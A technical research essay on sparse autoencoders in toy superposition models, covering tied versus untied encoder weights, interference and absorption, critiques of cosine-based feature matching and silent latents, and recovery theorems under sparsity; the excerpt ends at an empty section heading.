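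Removing positive interference requires a threshold. A ReLU with a negative bias provides one, but the bias also lowers every correct reading, as in the pentagon repair. A JumpReLU avoids this by passing a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returning zero otherwise. Cui and colleagues note that TopK and JumpReLU can both allow recovery despite positive overlaps. In the pentagon with unit columns, a neighbouring feature produces a reading of at most 0.31. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.31 would never fire for a neighbour alone, and it would read its own feature correctly above that value.

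A threshold only determines whether a latent fires. If feature 1 and a neighbour are both active at value 1, the reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1, and the JumpReLU passes the full 1.31. Correcting that error requires changing the encoder direction, but the same direction is used for every combination of features that occurs. Training should therefore fit it mainly to the combinations that are common and produce large errors.

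### Why symmetric toy networks hide the effect

In a regular pentagon, the compromise gives the same encoder direction as tying the encoder to the decoder. Features 2 and 5 lie 72 degrees to either side of W_1, and each leaks 0.31 into a latent whose encoder points along W_1. Tilting the encoder 18 degrees away from feature 2 removes that feature's leak, but it raises the leak from feature 5 to 0.62 if the latent keeps its response of 1 to its own feature. The sum of the two leaks is unchanged, but the sum of their squares doubles from 0.19 to 0.38.

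The general argument uses reflection in the line along W_1, which swaps feature 2 with feature 5 and feature 3 with feature 4. If all five features have the same frequency and range of values, an encoder tilted away from this line performs as well as its mirror image. If, in addition, only one feature is active at a time and the latent has no bias, the squared error of the latent's reading is a convex function of the encoder vector, as long as the latent responds to its own feature. Averaging an encoder with its mirror image therefore gives an encoder that lies along W_1 and performs at least as well.

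Inputs with two active features are balanced in the same way. To separate feature 1 exactly from feature 2, the encoder would have to tilt 18 degrees in one direction, and to separate it from feature 5, 18 degrees in the other. For features 3 and 4 the tilts are 54 degrees, again in opposite directions, so the four tilts average to zero. This symmetry guarantees only that a symmetric encoder has no tilt. The error is no longer convex on such inputs, so training could in principle settle on a tilted encoder or its mirror image.

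Many toy geometries have this property even without a mirror line, at least if we ignore the ReLU. Among encoders that respond to feature i with strength 1, the one with the smallest total squared interference points along F⁻¹W_i, where F = WW^T. In a tight frame, F is a multiple of the identity matrix, so F⁻¹ changes the length of W_i but not its direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) similarly attributes the appeal of tight frames to "painless" reconstruction, which recovers a vector from its dot products with the columns by using the same columns again.

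Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spectral Superposition* that tight frames arise in toy networks that use their full capacity. Each column then lies in a single eigenspace of F, so F only rescales it. Their result covers the polygons, simplices (such as triangles and tetrahedra) and antiprisms found in earlier work. In one of their examples, three features form a triangle in a plane and two form an antipodal pair on the perpendicular axis. F multiplies vectors in the plane by 3/2 and vectors on the axis by 2. The best linear encoder direction for each of the five features therefore matches its column, even though the two groups have different geometries.

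An encoder direction tilts away from its decoder direction when the neighbouring features are unevenly spaced or occur at different frequencies. If we remove feature 5 from the pentagon, the encoder for feature 1 can tilt 18 degrees away from feature 2. It then gives 1 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and negative values for features 3 and 4, which the ReLU sets to zero. The latent is therefore exact whenever only one feature is active, even though the layer stores four features in two dimensions. Uneven frequencies have a weaker effect. In the full pentagon, if feature 2 occurs three times as often as feature 5, the average squared leak from the two is smallest at a tilt of about 9 degrees, where the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions is still 0.99.

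Callum McDougall, who wrote the pentagon exercise, said in an online discussion that toy superposition models are often too symmetric and too simple for untied weights to be useful, and that tying the weights can therefore fix many problems. The geometry supports this, and it also means that good results with tied weights on a symmetric toy network are weak evidence about networks whose features have uneven neighbours.

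### What researchers found in language models in 2023

In early work on language models, Bricken and colleagues reported clear differences between the encoder and decoder directions. Latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions offset in a way that reduced crosstalk between them. Their example was three latents that fired on different kinds of base64 string (base64 is a way of writing binary data as text). The three had similar decoder directions, and their encoder directions were also similar but tilted further apart. The 60-degree example shows the same pattern more strongly.

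Bricken and colleagues described the encoder as a linear approximation to a sparse coding algorithm that takes several nonlinear steps. For each input, such an algorithm can determine which features are present and how much each contributes to the others' readings. The encoder has only one fixed vector per latent, so its corrections have to work reasonably well across all inputs. They offered this explanation as intuition and anecdotal evidence, without rigorously comparing tied and untied autoencoders.

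Neel Nanda measured this difference in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). Nanda trained an untied autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of another one-layer language model, then excluded the roughly 60% of latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. For the remaining latents, the median cosine between encoder and decoder directions was 0.5. Most values clustered around the median, with a second cluster near 0.75 that Nanda could not explain.

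Nanda distinguished a "representation" direction, which a feature contributes when present, from a "detection" direction, onto which one projects to read the feature's strength. The two naturally coincide if all representation directions are at right angles, which superposition rules out. Nanda concluded that the best detection direction is plausibly different and that the weights should not be tied. But overlap alone isn't enough to make the directions differ. The pentagon's columns overlap, and its best encoder directions still coincide with them. The overlaps must also not balance out, which seems a safe assumption for a language model, where the base64 latents, for instance, sit in a tight group.

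If interference alone explained a cosine of 0.5, three quarters of the squared length of a typical decoder direction would have to lie in the span of the directions that its encoder cancels. One cancelled direction 30 degrees away would be enough, as would many with small overlaps. A reader of Nanda's post measured the cosines between the decoder directions of different frequent latents and found a variance of 0.002, four times the value for random directions. With that variance, roughly 375 cancelled directions at near right angles to one another would cover three quarters of the squared length. The autoencoder had about 6,500 frequent latents, so it is at least possible that interference alone explains the cosine.

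Another reader observed that the dot product of the encoder and decoder vectors was close to 1 for frequent latents, both in a run by Bricken and colleagues and in Nanda's autoencoder. With a cosine of 0.5, the lengths of the two vectors must multiply to 2 to give a dot product of 1. This fits the same account, because the encoder in the 60-degree example also gets longer as it tilts, which keeps its response to its own feature at 1.

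These measurements do not establish that the encoders were cancelling interference. Nanda's code contained a bug that let the decoder lengths drift away from one, and Nanda warned that it might have affected the other results. A low cosine can also arise when activations hardly vary along some direction. An encoder component along that direction has almost no effect on the latent's firing, so training does little to remove it, but it still lowers the cosine. The size of the gap also differs between autoencoders. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report high alignment between the two directions in autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models.

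### An identity for interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derived an identity that shows where interference can go in an autoencoder. If latent i is active, the ReLU leaves its value unchanged, so f_i = w_i · h + b_i. The hidden activation is the reconstruction plus an error r, or h = Σ_j f_j d_j + r, where for simplicity the decoder has no bias. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

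0 = (w_i · d_i − 1) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · d_j) f_j + b_i + w_i · r

The first term is the error in the latent's response to its own decoder direction. The second term, the sum, is the interference from the other active latents, the third is the bias, and the last is the effect of the reconstruction error on the latent. Costa and Tolooshams call the identity "encoder consistency" and also average it over the inputs on which latent i is active.

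The identity is true of any such autoencoder, trained or not, because it only rearranges definitions. In the tied 60-degree example with both features at value 1, each latent fires at 1.5. The interference on latent 1 is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the last term is −0.75, so the reconstruction error offsets all of the interference. The identity becomes informative when training has left almost no room for the error to do this. If the active latents have the best possible strengths for their decoder directions, the reconstruction error r is at right angles to those directions. With tied weights, the last term is then zero, so something else has to offset the interference. Costa and Tolooshams identify four ways this can happen.

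To compare them, suppose that latent 1 fires only on inputs that contain feature 1 at value 1, that half of these inputs also contain feature 2 at value 1, and that latent 2 reads feature 2 correctly. The average interference on latent 1 is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last assumption does not hold in the row for decoder directions, because moving both directions changes both latents' readings.

| Adjustment | Reading of latent 1, feature 1 alone | Reading of latent 1, both features |
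|---|---|---|
| None (tied weights, no bias) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Spread the decoder directions evenly to 90 degrees | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Set the encoder bias to −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Shorten the encoder vector to 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Untie the encoder direction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A bias or a shorter encoder vector makes the reading correct on average, but too low when feature 2 is absent and too high when it is present. If the average interference is negative, the encoder vector must be longer instead. Only the untied encoder direction gives the correct reading whether or not feature 2 is present.

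Moving the decoder directions harms recovery most. An autoencoder with tied weights of length one and no bias can adjust only these directions. Costa and Tolooshams prove that, for two active latents with overlapping directions, a small enough training step on one input reduces the squared overlap, unless both latents contribute the same vector. Training therefore pushes latents that fire together towards right angles. In the 60-degree example, two perpendicular latents can't both match their columns, but they reconstruct every activation exactly if both columns lie within the quarter-plane between them. If the latents spread evenly, each ends up 15 degrees from its column. With a weak L1 penalty, the loss is lower when one latent matches its column exactly and the other is 30 degrees off. The second latent's cosine with its column is then 0.87, so it would fail the 0.90 threshold that Bal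 uses.

An untied encoder can leave the decoder directions alone. For a fixed set of active latents whose decoder directions are linearly independent, Costa and Tolooshams give the ideal encoder as

W_S = D_S (D_S^T D_S)⁻¹

where the columns of D_S are the decoder directions of the active latents and the columns of W_S are their ideal encoder directions. With d_1 and d_2 at 60 degrees, this formula gives w_1 = (1, −0.58) and w_2 = (0, 1.15). A different set of active latents has a different ideal encoder, as the four opposing tilts in the pentagon showed, so a single trained encoder can only approximate them all. Costa and Tolooshams predict that w_i · d_j should be close to zero for pairs that often fire strongly together, even if their decoder directions overlap, and they tested this on the small language model Pythia-160M.

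Their theory applies only to a fixed set of active latents and explains little about how training arrives at that set. An autoencoder may also use several of the adjustments at once, so the encoder's tilt need not account for all of the interference the autoencoder handles.

### Should the weights be tied?

Bricken et al. and Nanda treat the difference between encoder and decoder directions as useful noise cancelling. Aidan Ewart, who co-authored an early paper that used tied weights, saw some merit in this view. Ewart pointed out in an online comment that a latent with untied weights can subtract its reading along one direction from its reading along another, which could remove noise when two features have overlapping directions but never occur together. But Ewart did not consider more expressive power a goal in itself. FISTA, an iterative sparse coding method, had achieved lower reconstruction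 error than sparse autoencoders at the same sparsity, yet Anthropic had found that FISTA's dictionaries worked less well.

The argument for tying the encoder directions to the decoder directions comes from feature absorption. According to Bal, Chanin and colleagues found latents in language-model autoencoders that seemed to track one concept but failed to fire on some inputs where it was clearly present, because more specific latents represented the concept there instead. On this view, an untied encoder lets the autoencoder gain sparsity by keeping a latent off even when its concept is present.

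Sparsity can make a latent's encoder direction differ from its decoder direction even when there is no interference to cancel. Suppose a general feature has the column g = (1, 0), a specific feature has the column s = (0, 1), and the specific feature never occurs without the general one. The columns are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. If each latent follows one true feature, an input with both features at value 1 activates two latents, with strengths that add up to 2. An autoencoder can reduce this total to 1.41 by giving the second latent the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71), so that it reconstructs the whole input alone. This works only if the general latent is inactive when both features are active. Its decoder direction can stay at (1, 0), but an encoder direction of (1, −1) gives it an activation of 1 when the general feature is active alone and 0 when both are active.

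The resulting weights look exactly like noise cancelling. The two decoder directions are 45 degrees apart. The general latent's encoder direction is at right angles to the other latent's decoder direction and has a cosine of 0.71, the sine of 45 degrees, with the general latent's own decoder direction. An autoencoder that correctly separated two mutually exclusive features 45 degrees apart would have the same weights, so neither encoder-decoder cosines nor the products w_i · d_j can settle the dispute. Costa and Tolooshams accept that identifying absorption requires evidence beyond their measure of interference.

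The two explanations differ on whether the general feature is present when its latent doesn't fire. In a toy network, one can take the inputs on which the specific latent fires and the general latent doesn't, and look up the general feature's value in x. That value should be zero if the encoder is cancelling interference, and will be well above zero if the specific latent has taken over the general feature's contribution. The columns of W provide a second check, because a latent that has taken over another feature's contribution has a decoder direction between two of those columns. In a language model, the first test needs labels for the general feature that don't come from the autoencoder.

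Tying the weights helps with g and s but hurts with the 60-degree pair. With g and s, a tied latent that points along g must fire whenever the general feature is active, so tying prevents this kind of hiding without worsening reconstruction. With the 60-degree pair, tying without a bias pushes the decoder directions away from the true columns. With untied weights, the true directions reconstruct every activation exactly, and the L1 penalty is lower for them than for any other exact solution with two latents. McDougall, when asked for a case in which untied weights find better representations than tied ones, knew of no specific example, but the 60-degree pair is one, at least for autoencoders without biases.

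Tying also doesn't reliably prevent absorption. *Broken Latents* reports that tied autoencoders seemed to solve the problem in earlier toy experiments, but tied autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something like it. Tying failed in toy settings too when the autoencoder had fewer latents than there were true features. So a latent can have identical encoder and decoder directions and still be an inaccurate indicator of when its feature is present.

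## Can a feature be matched by the decoder and missed by the encoder?

The decoder can match a feature that the encoder misses, because cosine matching uses only the decoder. Bal tested how often this happens by intervening on the latents, and found some that match a feature almost perfectly but never fire for it. In Bal's rerun, every such latent points in the opposite direction to its feature, so it is doubtful whether these should count as matches.

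### Three tests of a matched latent

Bal tested a good TopK autoencoder with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. For each of the 22 kept features, Bal selected the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity to that feature.

The simplest test is the fired fraction, which Bal measures on 500 inputs that contain only the feature being tested. A latent that fires on none of them is silent, or what Bal calls "causally inert".

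For ablation, Bal uses the same kind of input, encodes its hidden activation, sets the matched latent to zero, decodes, and passes the result through the toy network's output stage. If the latent carries the feature, that feature's output should fall while the other 31 barely change. The ablation specificity is the fall in the feature's output divided by the average absolute change in the others, so a ratio near 1 means the latent affects its own feature about as much as it affects the others on average.

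In steering, the reverse test, Bal takes inputs without the feature, sets the latent to a fixed value, and measures how much the feature's output rises compared with the other features' outputs.

Ablation depends on the encoder, since setting a latent to zero changes nothing if it was already zero. Steering bypasses the encoder, since raising latent j by v adds v(d_j · W_i) to the toy network's output for feature i before the ReLU, and for a given v this amount depends only on the decoder direction and the network's weights. A latent whose decoder direction has a cosine near 1 with the feature's direction should therefore pass the steering test almost automatically.

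The toy network's output ReLU also helps make both ratios large. It sets negative readings to zero, which hides many of the side effects that would otherwise increase the denominator.

### Two runs with different results

Bal ran the tests once on the original autoencoders and again on the two from the reproducible rerun.

| | Good (k = 4), first run | Poor (k = 13), first run | Good, rerun | Poor, rerun |
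|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 2 or 3 of 22 (average over seeds) | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Silent latents among all 22 pairs | 2 | 17 | 2 | not reported |
| Silent latents among matches of at least 0.90 | 2 | 1 named | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0 | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 21.4 | 37.7 | 16.9 |

The good autoencoder gave the same counts in both runs, although its median steering specificity fell by a factor of four. The rerun medians include a few chance matches to dropped features, so small differences in them mean little.

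The poor autoencoder changed much more in the rerun. It recovered many more features and must have had far fewer silent latents. Even if the matched latents for all four unrecovered features never fired, 7 of 22 latents would have been silent, compared with 17 of 22 before.

Bal also checked whether latents with a higher cosine have a higher ablation specificity. Among latents that fired in the rerun, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 for the good autoencoder and 0.47 for the poor one. Bal concludes that cosine is least trustworthy where an audit is most needed. That may be right, but the 0.47 was computed from 18 pairs, and its standard 95% interval is about 0 to 0.77.

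### The 77% figure

In Bal's first run, the features in 17 of the 22 matched pairs (77%) were causally inert. The 22 include every matched pair, whatever its cosine. However, the full title of the forum post announcing the run, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), gives 77% as the share of "recovered" features that were inert, and the abstract of Bal's paper also applies the figure to features that pass the 0.90 threshold. Bal names only one of the 17 as passing that threshold, feature 20, which has a cosine of 0.92.

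The other 16 can't all have passed, because the autoencoder would then have recovered at least 77% of the features, and Bal reports that it recovered 11%. For most of the 17, the latent tested pointed in a different direction from the feature, so it is unsurprising that it didn't fire for the feature.

An autoencoder can still reconstruct a feature when the latent matched to it does not activate. At k = 13, the original autoencoders left less than 0.1% of the hidden layer's squared length unexplained, so other latents must have been reconstructing the features whose matched latents were inactive.

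The rerun gives a better estimate of how often a match above the threshold is silent. This happened in 2 of 22 matches for the good autoencoder and 3 of 18 for the poor one. The silent matches were very close, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998.

### Two features on one line

Bal traced all five silent matches to antipodal pairs. In the good autoencoder, latent 78 is the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8, whose columns point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998). The latent points along feature 1's column and fires on every input that contains feature 1 alone, where ablating it gives a specificity of 535. It never fires for feature 8, although its absolute cosine with that column is 0.9997. Features 0 and 5 share latent 22 in the same way.

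Latent 78 does not activate when feature 8 is the only feature in the input. The hidden activation then points opposite to the latent's direction, so the latent's pre-activation is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

Steering still works for both features. Forcing latent 78 to a positive value raises feature 1's output, and forcing it to a negative value raises feature 8's, with a specificity of 310. Bal therefore distinguishes "read-inert" latents, which don't respond to a feature, from "write-inert" latents, which can't be used to produce it. Bal classes latent 78 as read-inert but not write-inert for feature 8.

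But the autoencoder can never give latent 78 a negative activation. Steering feature 8 this way just subtracts a vector from the hidden layer, and any vector along the same line would work equally well. The test confirms that the line is right, which was already clear from the cosine.

### Does another latent cover feature 8?

Bal's explanation is that the autoencoder learned one latent per shared line. That would leave feature 8 without a latent of its own, because a latent along +d with a non-negative activation can't reconstruct a feature along −d. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have a second latent along −d that the matching didn't select.

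Unsigned matching makes this easy to miss. If two columns are exactly opposite, every latent has the same absolute cosine with both. Whichever latent lies closest to the line is then the best match for both features, even when each has an excellent latent of its own. Here is a hypothetical case:

| Latent | Cosine with feature 1 | Cosine with feature 8 | Fires for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9999 | −0.9999 | Feature 1 |
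| B | −0.9990 | 0.9990 | Feature 8 |

Unsigned matching assigns latent A to both features and reports a silent match for feature 8. Latent B, which represents feature 8 almost perfectly, doesn't appear in the results. Bal argues that improving the autoencoder cannot remove this kind of silent match. That is true for exactly opposite columns, but here the scoring rule causes the silent match.

Bal doesn't report whether such a latent exists. The published code records only one matched latent per feature, with its cosine and sign, so a second would not appear in the record. Bal deliberately let features share a latent so that collisions would be visible, but a collision alone doesn't show whether a feature has no latent of its own or has one that the matching overlooked.

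The reconstruction loss suggests that other latents reconstruct a feature when its matched latent is silent. A kept feature that no latents reconstruct adds about 0.05 × ⅓ = 0.017 to the average loss, assuming a column of length one, so two would add 0.033. In the first run, two matched latents were silent, but the total loss at k = 4 averaged only 0.011. Either a latent along −d or a combination of other latents must have been reconstructing those features.

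Features 2 and 4 form a third antipodal pair. In the poor autoencoder's rerun, one latent was the best match for both features, but it did not fire for one of them. In the good autoencoder, trained on the same toy network, the matched latents for both features fired. A single non-negative latent would not normally fire for two features that point in opposite directions, so the good autoencoder probably had a separate latent for each.

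*AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes autoencoders with signed activations, argues that non-negative autoencoders either split a two-sided concept between two latents or lose one side. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic data with 128 two-sided axes in 512 dimensions. They looked for the best latent for each side separately and compared its activation with the true value. The slope relating the two should be 1.

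With 128 latents, a non-negative gated autoencoder (which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) had slopes of 0.59 on the positive side and −0.05 on the negative side. With 256 latents, enough for both sides of every axis, the slopes were 1.02 and 1.04. In a smaller test with eight antipodal pairs in a plane, the non-negative autoencoder with 16 latents again learned one decoder direction per feature.

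Bal's autoencoders had 128 latents for 22 features, which was ample room for both sides, but having room isn't always enough. In the 128-axis test, an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty failed on the negative side even with 256 latents. Negative values in that data were rarer and usually smaller, which made them harder to learn than the evenly matched features in Bal's network.

Theory also allows each feature to have its own latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that an optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty and non-negative activations. A dictionary that gives two sparse, independent features a latent each satisfies this condition whatever the angle between the features' directions, including 180 degrees. The analysis leaves out the encoder and the TopK step, so it doesn't explain the results of Bal's training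 runs.

Pairs of latents on one line also occur in language models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that latents active on a large share of tokens tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions. They score a latent by comparing it with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and taking the largest product. Two nearly opposite latents score close to 1 because both cosines are close to −1. The same calculation on latent 78 would show whether another latent lies on the same line.

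### What signed matching would change

Bal ignores the sign of the cosine because a direction and its negation are equally good geometric matches. That is reasonable when activations can be negative, but these autoencoders only add positive multiples of their decoder directions, so a cosine of −1 is the worst possible match.

Bal ran into the same problem with steering. An early version of the code always pushed latents in the positive direction, and a check on a latent with the opposite sign showed exactly zero effect. Bal then made the sign a required input for steering but left it out of the matching score.

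Signed matching would require a latent whose cosine with feature 8 is at least +0.90. If such a latent exists and fires, the match is no longer silent, and the feature still counts as recovered by the good autoencoder. If none exists, the feature counts as unrecovered, and the decoder comparison alone is enough to detect the problem. The decoder would match a feature that the encoder misses only if a latent pointed along feature 8's column and still didn't fire. If neither of the good autoencoder's two silent features had a positive match, its recovery would fall from 22 to 20.

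Requiring each latent to match only one feature would not solve the problem if the matching still used absolute cosines. In the hypothetical case, assigning A to feature 1 and B to feature 8 gives the same total absolute cosine as the reverse assignment, in which both matches would be silent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses one-to-one matching on absolute cosines. This does little harm there because the 16,384 true directions are random vectors in 768 dimensions, and two of them are almost never close to opposite. Trained toy networks, however, routinely produce opposite pairs.

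### Latents that lose the TopK competition

A latent whose encoder reading has the right sign can also fail to fire because k other latents have larger readings. In the earlier example, two latents 30 degrees to either side of a feature's column reconstruct it exactly at 0.58a each. With k = 2, they keep a third latent from ever firing for this feature if its encoder reading is only 0.5a, even though its decoder direction lies exactly along the column.

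Bal considers this the main cause of the 17 silent latents in the first run, but reports neither their signs nor their encoder readings. When the best match is mostly due to chance, about half of the matched latents should point the wrong way, and those would rarely fire even without competition. The poor autoencoder also has more places to fill than the good one. Its latents may have been silent because they were only weakly related to the features Bal assigned to them.

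In the rerun, one borderline latent, with a cosine of 0.924, is so close to both the recovery threshold and the TopK cut-off that rounding differences between software builds change the result. Bal shows 18 recovered features with 3 silent matches on Linux, and 19 with 4 on Windows. The extra silent match isn't part of an antipodal pair.

The encoder values before the TopK step would show whether a latent is inactive because it points the wrong way or because other latents had larger values. In the first case the value should be negative, and in the second it is positive but below the cut-off. Raising k at test time would activate only the second kind of latent. Absorption can also keep a latent inactive, but it is unlikely here because Bal's features occur independently.

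An unsuitable k may also be detectable without knowing the true features. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that, in a toy model with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the decoder directions overlapped least when L0 was close to the true number of active features. Bal's model has far more superposition, so the method would need testing there before anyone relied on it to choose between k = 4 and k = 13.

### Latents that fire too often

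A latent that fires on every input has a fired fraction of 1, so a score of 1 doesn't show that the encoder has found the feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthesized data, treats each latent as a detector for its matched feature. The latent's recall is the share of inputs containing the feature that make it fire, and its precision is the share of its firings on which the feature is present. Bal's fired fraction is recall measured in the easy case where no other feature is active.

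The encoder's precision can be very poor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) scores decoder directions and activations separately, and reports that its ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90% of all features, with a precision of about 0.1. A test for silent latents would detect almost no problems in these autoencoders, and would also miss the spurious firing of Bal's good autoencoder on inputs without any kept feature.

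Ablation doesn't fill this gap, because Bal performs it only on inputs that contain the feature. The tests also leave out inputs with several active features, where more latents compete for the k places. The rerun uses one toy network and two autoencoders with one seed each, and Bal computes confidence intervals by resampling the features, so they don't account for differences between training runs. The pipeline takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor, so repeating it with signed matching and more seeds would take little time.

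## How does the degree of superposition affect recovery?

Recovery gets harder as more features are active at once in a layer with few dimensions. The number of stored features matters less on its own. In principle, a layer can store ten times as many features as it has dimensions and still allow recovery, as long as inputs rarely contain more than one or two of them.

"Degree of superposition" can mean the packing ratio n/m, the sparsity S, or the overlap between the columns of W. The experimenter chooses the packing ratio and the sparsity, and the network learns the overlap.

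### Packing ratio, sparsity and overlap

The packing ratio, n/m, sets a minimum for the average overlap. If the columns have length one, the total squared overlap is at least n(n − m)/m, so each feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least n/m − 1 on average. An antipodal pair has a packing ratio of 2, and each feature's total is 1, all of it from its one partner. A pentagon has a ratio of 2.5 and a total of 1.5 per feature, with 0.19 from the two neighbouring corners and 1.31 from the two further corners.

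Sparsity determines how often these overlaps matter. Another feature can disturb the reading of feature 1 only when it is active, which happens with probability 1 − S. Raising S from 0.9 to 0.99 makes each disturbance ten times rarer but leaves the minimum overlap unchanged.

The toy network can still concentrate a feature's overlap on one partner or spread it over a hundred, and it can make most overlaps negative so that the ReLU removes them. It can also drop features, which lowers the packing ratio of those it stores. Raising S and retraining the network therefore changes all of these together. To isolate the effect of S on the autoencoder, one would keep W fixed and vary only the inputs.

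Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, explain mathematically why sparsity makes overlap worthwhile. Their toy network has no bias and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Cubing reduces an interference of 0.2 to 0.008 and leaves a correct reading of 1 unchanged. They measure a network's gain as the reduction in error relative to a network that always outputs zero. Without overlap, the gain is at most of order pm, where p = 1 − S. With overlap and a cubic activation, it can reach order pm³, as long as p is below about 1/m³ and there are more than m³ features. At p = 1/m³, if a network stores m³ features, about one of them is active per input. Overlap therefore gives its full advantage when features mostly occur one at a time, which is also when they are easiest to recover.

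### Two cautions from a sweep of toy networks

Bal trained toy networks with 20 hidden dimensions at packing ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and seven sparsities (S) from 0 to 0.99. All features were equally important, and each setting had three seeds. At a packing ratio of 2, 74% of the features shared dimensions at S = 0.3. At ratios of 4 and 8, no features shared dimensions at S = 0.3, but about half did at S = 0.6. At S = 0.8 and above, no feature had a dimension to itself at any ratio above 1.

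These percentages don't measure how many features each network stored, because Bal's measure can count a dropped feature as having its own dimension. At ratios of 4 and 8 and S = 0.3, the networks probably stored about 20 features and dropped the rest.

At a packing ratio of 1, every feature can have its own dimension, so superposition is unnecessary. Yet in Bal's first sweep, about 8% of features shared dimensions at S = 0.95 and 82% did at S = 0.99, because the networks had not finished training. At S = 0.99, a feature is active in one sample in a hundred, so its weights get a useful training signal a hundred times less often than with dense inputs. When Bal raised the training steps from 1,500 to 8,000, the sharing disappeared and the loss fell to almost zero.

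The same problem could affect the autoencoder, which learns from the same sparse inputs. If a study uses the same number of training steps at every sparsity, an autoencoder may miss directions at high S because they rarely appeared in its training data. Recovery would then appear to get worse where theory predicts it should be easiest.

The second caution concerns the kind of overlap. Bal's diffuse network stores 160 features in 20 dimensions without forming pairs. The typical cosine between two of its columns is about 0.2 in absolute value, much like that between random directions in 20 dimensions.

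The two networks should therefore produce different errors. In a network of antipodal pairs at right angles, a feature's partner can erase it completely, but no other feature affects it. In the diffuse network, no single feature can erase another, but every active feature shifts all the readings a little. With unit-length columns and two features active at value 1, the reading for an absent feature is typically about 0.3 above or below zero. A ReLU without a bias would remove only the negative false readings, whereas a threshold or TopK could also remove most of the positive ones. Bal did not train autoencoders on this network, so this prediction is untested.

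### A theory for very sparse features

The theorem for very sparse features is one of three that Cui and colleagues state for a tied autoencoder without biases or a penalty on its activations. All three assume independent features with the same sparsity S. They concern whether the latents with the lowest reconstruction error point along the columns of W, with any spare latents set to zero:

| Theorem | Sparsity | Number of latents | Assumption about the columns of W | Claim |
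|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form | Any S | At least n | Pairs or polygons | The true directions minimise the error |
| Optimality | S approaches 1 | At least n | No positive overlaps | The true directions minimise the error and give the true values |
| Uniqueness | S approaches 1 | Exactly n | No positive overlaps | No other latents minimise the error |

The proofs also use columns of length one. A tied latent that copies a longer column would overstate its feature's value.

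The optimality theorem holds because inputs with one active feature dominate the loss as S approaches 1, as they do in the toy network's own training, and the autoencoder reconstructs these inputs exactly. The matching latent gives the correct value, and the other latents have zero or negative pre-activations, which the ReLU sets to zero.

The assumption about overlaps limits the theorem to packing ratios of at most 2, so it does not cover the pentagon or Bal's diffuse network. In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can have no positive overlaps with one another, and a set of 2m must consist of m antipodal pairs at right angles to each other.

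S must be closer to 1 when the network has more features. For 95% of non-empty inputs to contain a single active feature, S must be about 0.975 with 5 features, about 0.995 with 22, and about 0.9995 with 200. With 200 features and S = 0.99, an input has two active features on average, so this case is still far from the limit in the theorem.

### Two inputs that the latents misread

In one of their two examples of denser inputs, Cui and colleagues give feature 1 its own dimension and make features 2 and 3 an antipodal pair. The features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the hidden activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). Latents along the true directions reconstruct this activation perfectly, but they activate at 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 1 appears strongest even though feature 2 is twice as strong. Cui and colleagues call this effect feature shrinking.

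An input with the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produces the same hidden activation, so the toy network has already discarded the information needed to tell the two inputs apart, and a better autoencoder could not recover it. At S = 0.95, an active feature's partner is also active 5% of the time, and the reading is wrong in those cases.

In the other example, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features have disappeared. Cui and colleagues call this feature vanishing.

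The triangle loses information in the hidden layer and again in the tied encoder. Its three columns add up to zero, so equal amounts of all three features cancel in the hidden layer. Feature values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 therefore give the same hidden activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which a solver would return if it minimized non-negative values. The tied encoder loses more because each overlap is −0.5, which lowers each feature's reading by half the other feature's value. The reading is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for feature 1 and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for feature 2.

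| | Antipodal pair plus one feature | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Smallest values with the same hidden activation | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| Values read by latents along the true directions | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Squared error in the hidden activation | 0 | 0.03 |
| Squared error in the feature values | 1.28 | 0.50 |

Cui and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between the two kinds of error. If e is the list of errors in the feature values, the squared error in the hidden activation minus the squared error in the values equals

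e^T (W^T W − I) e

where I is the identity matrix. Negative overlaps make this gap negative when the latents underestimate every feature, as they do in both examples. The reconstruction then looks much better than the readings are.

### Where the theorems fail

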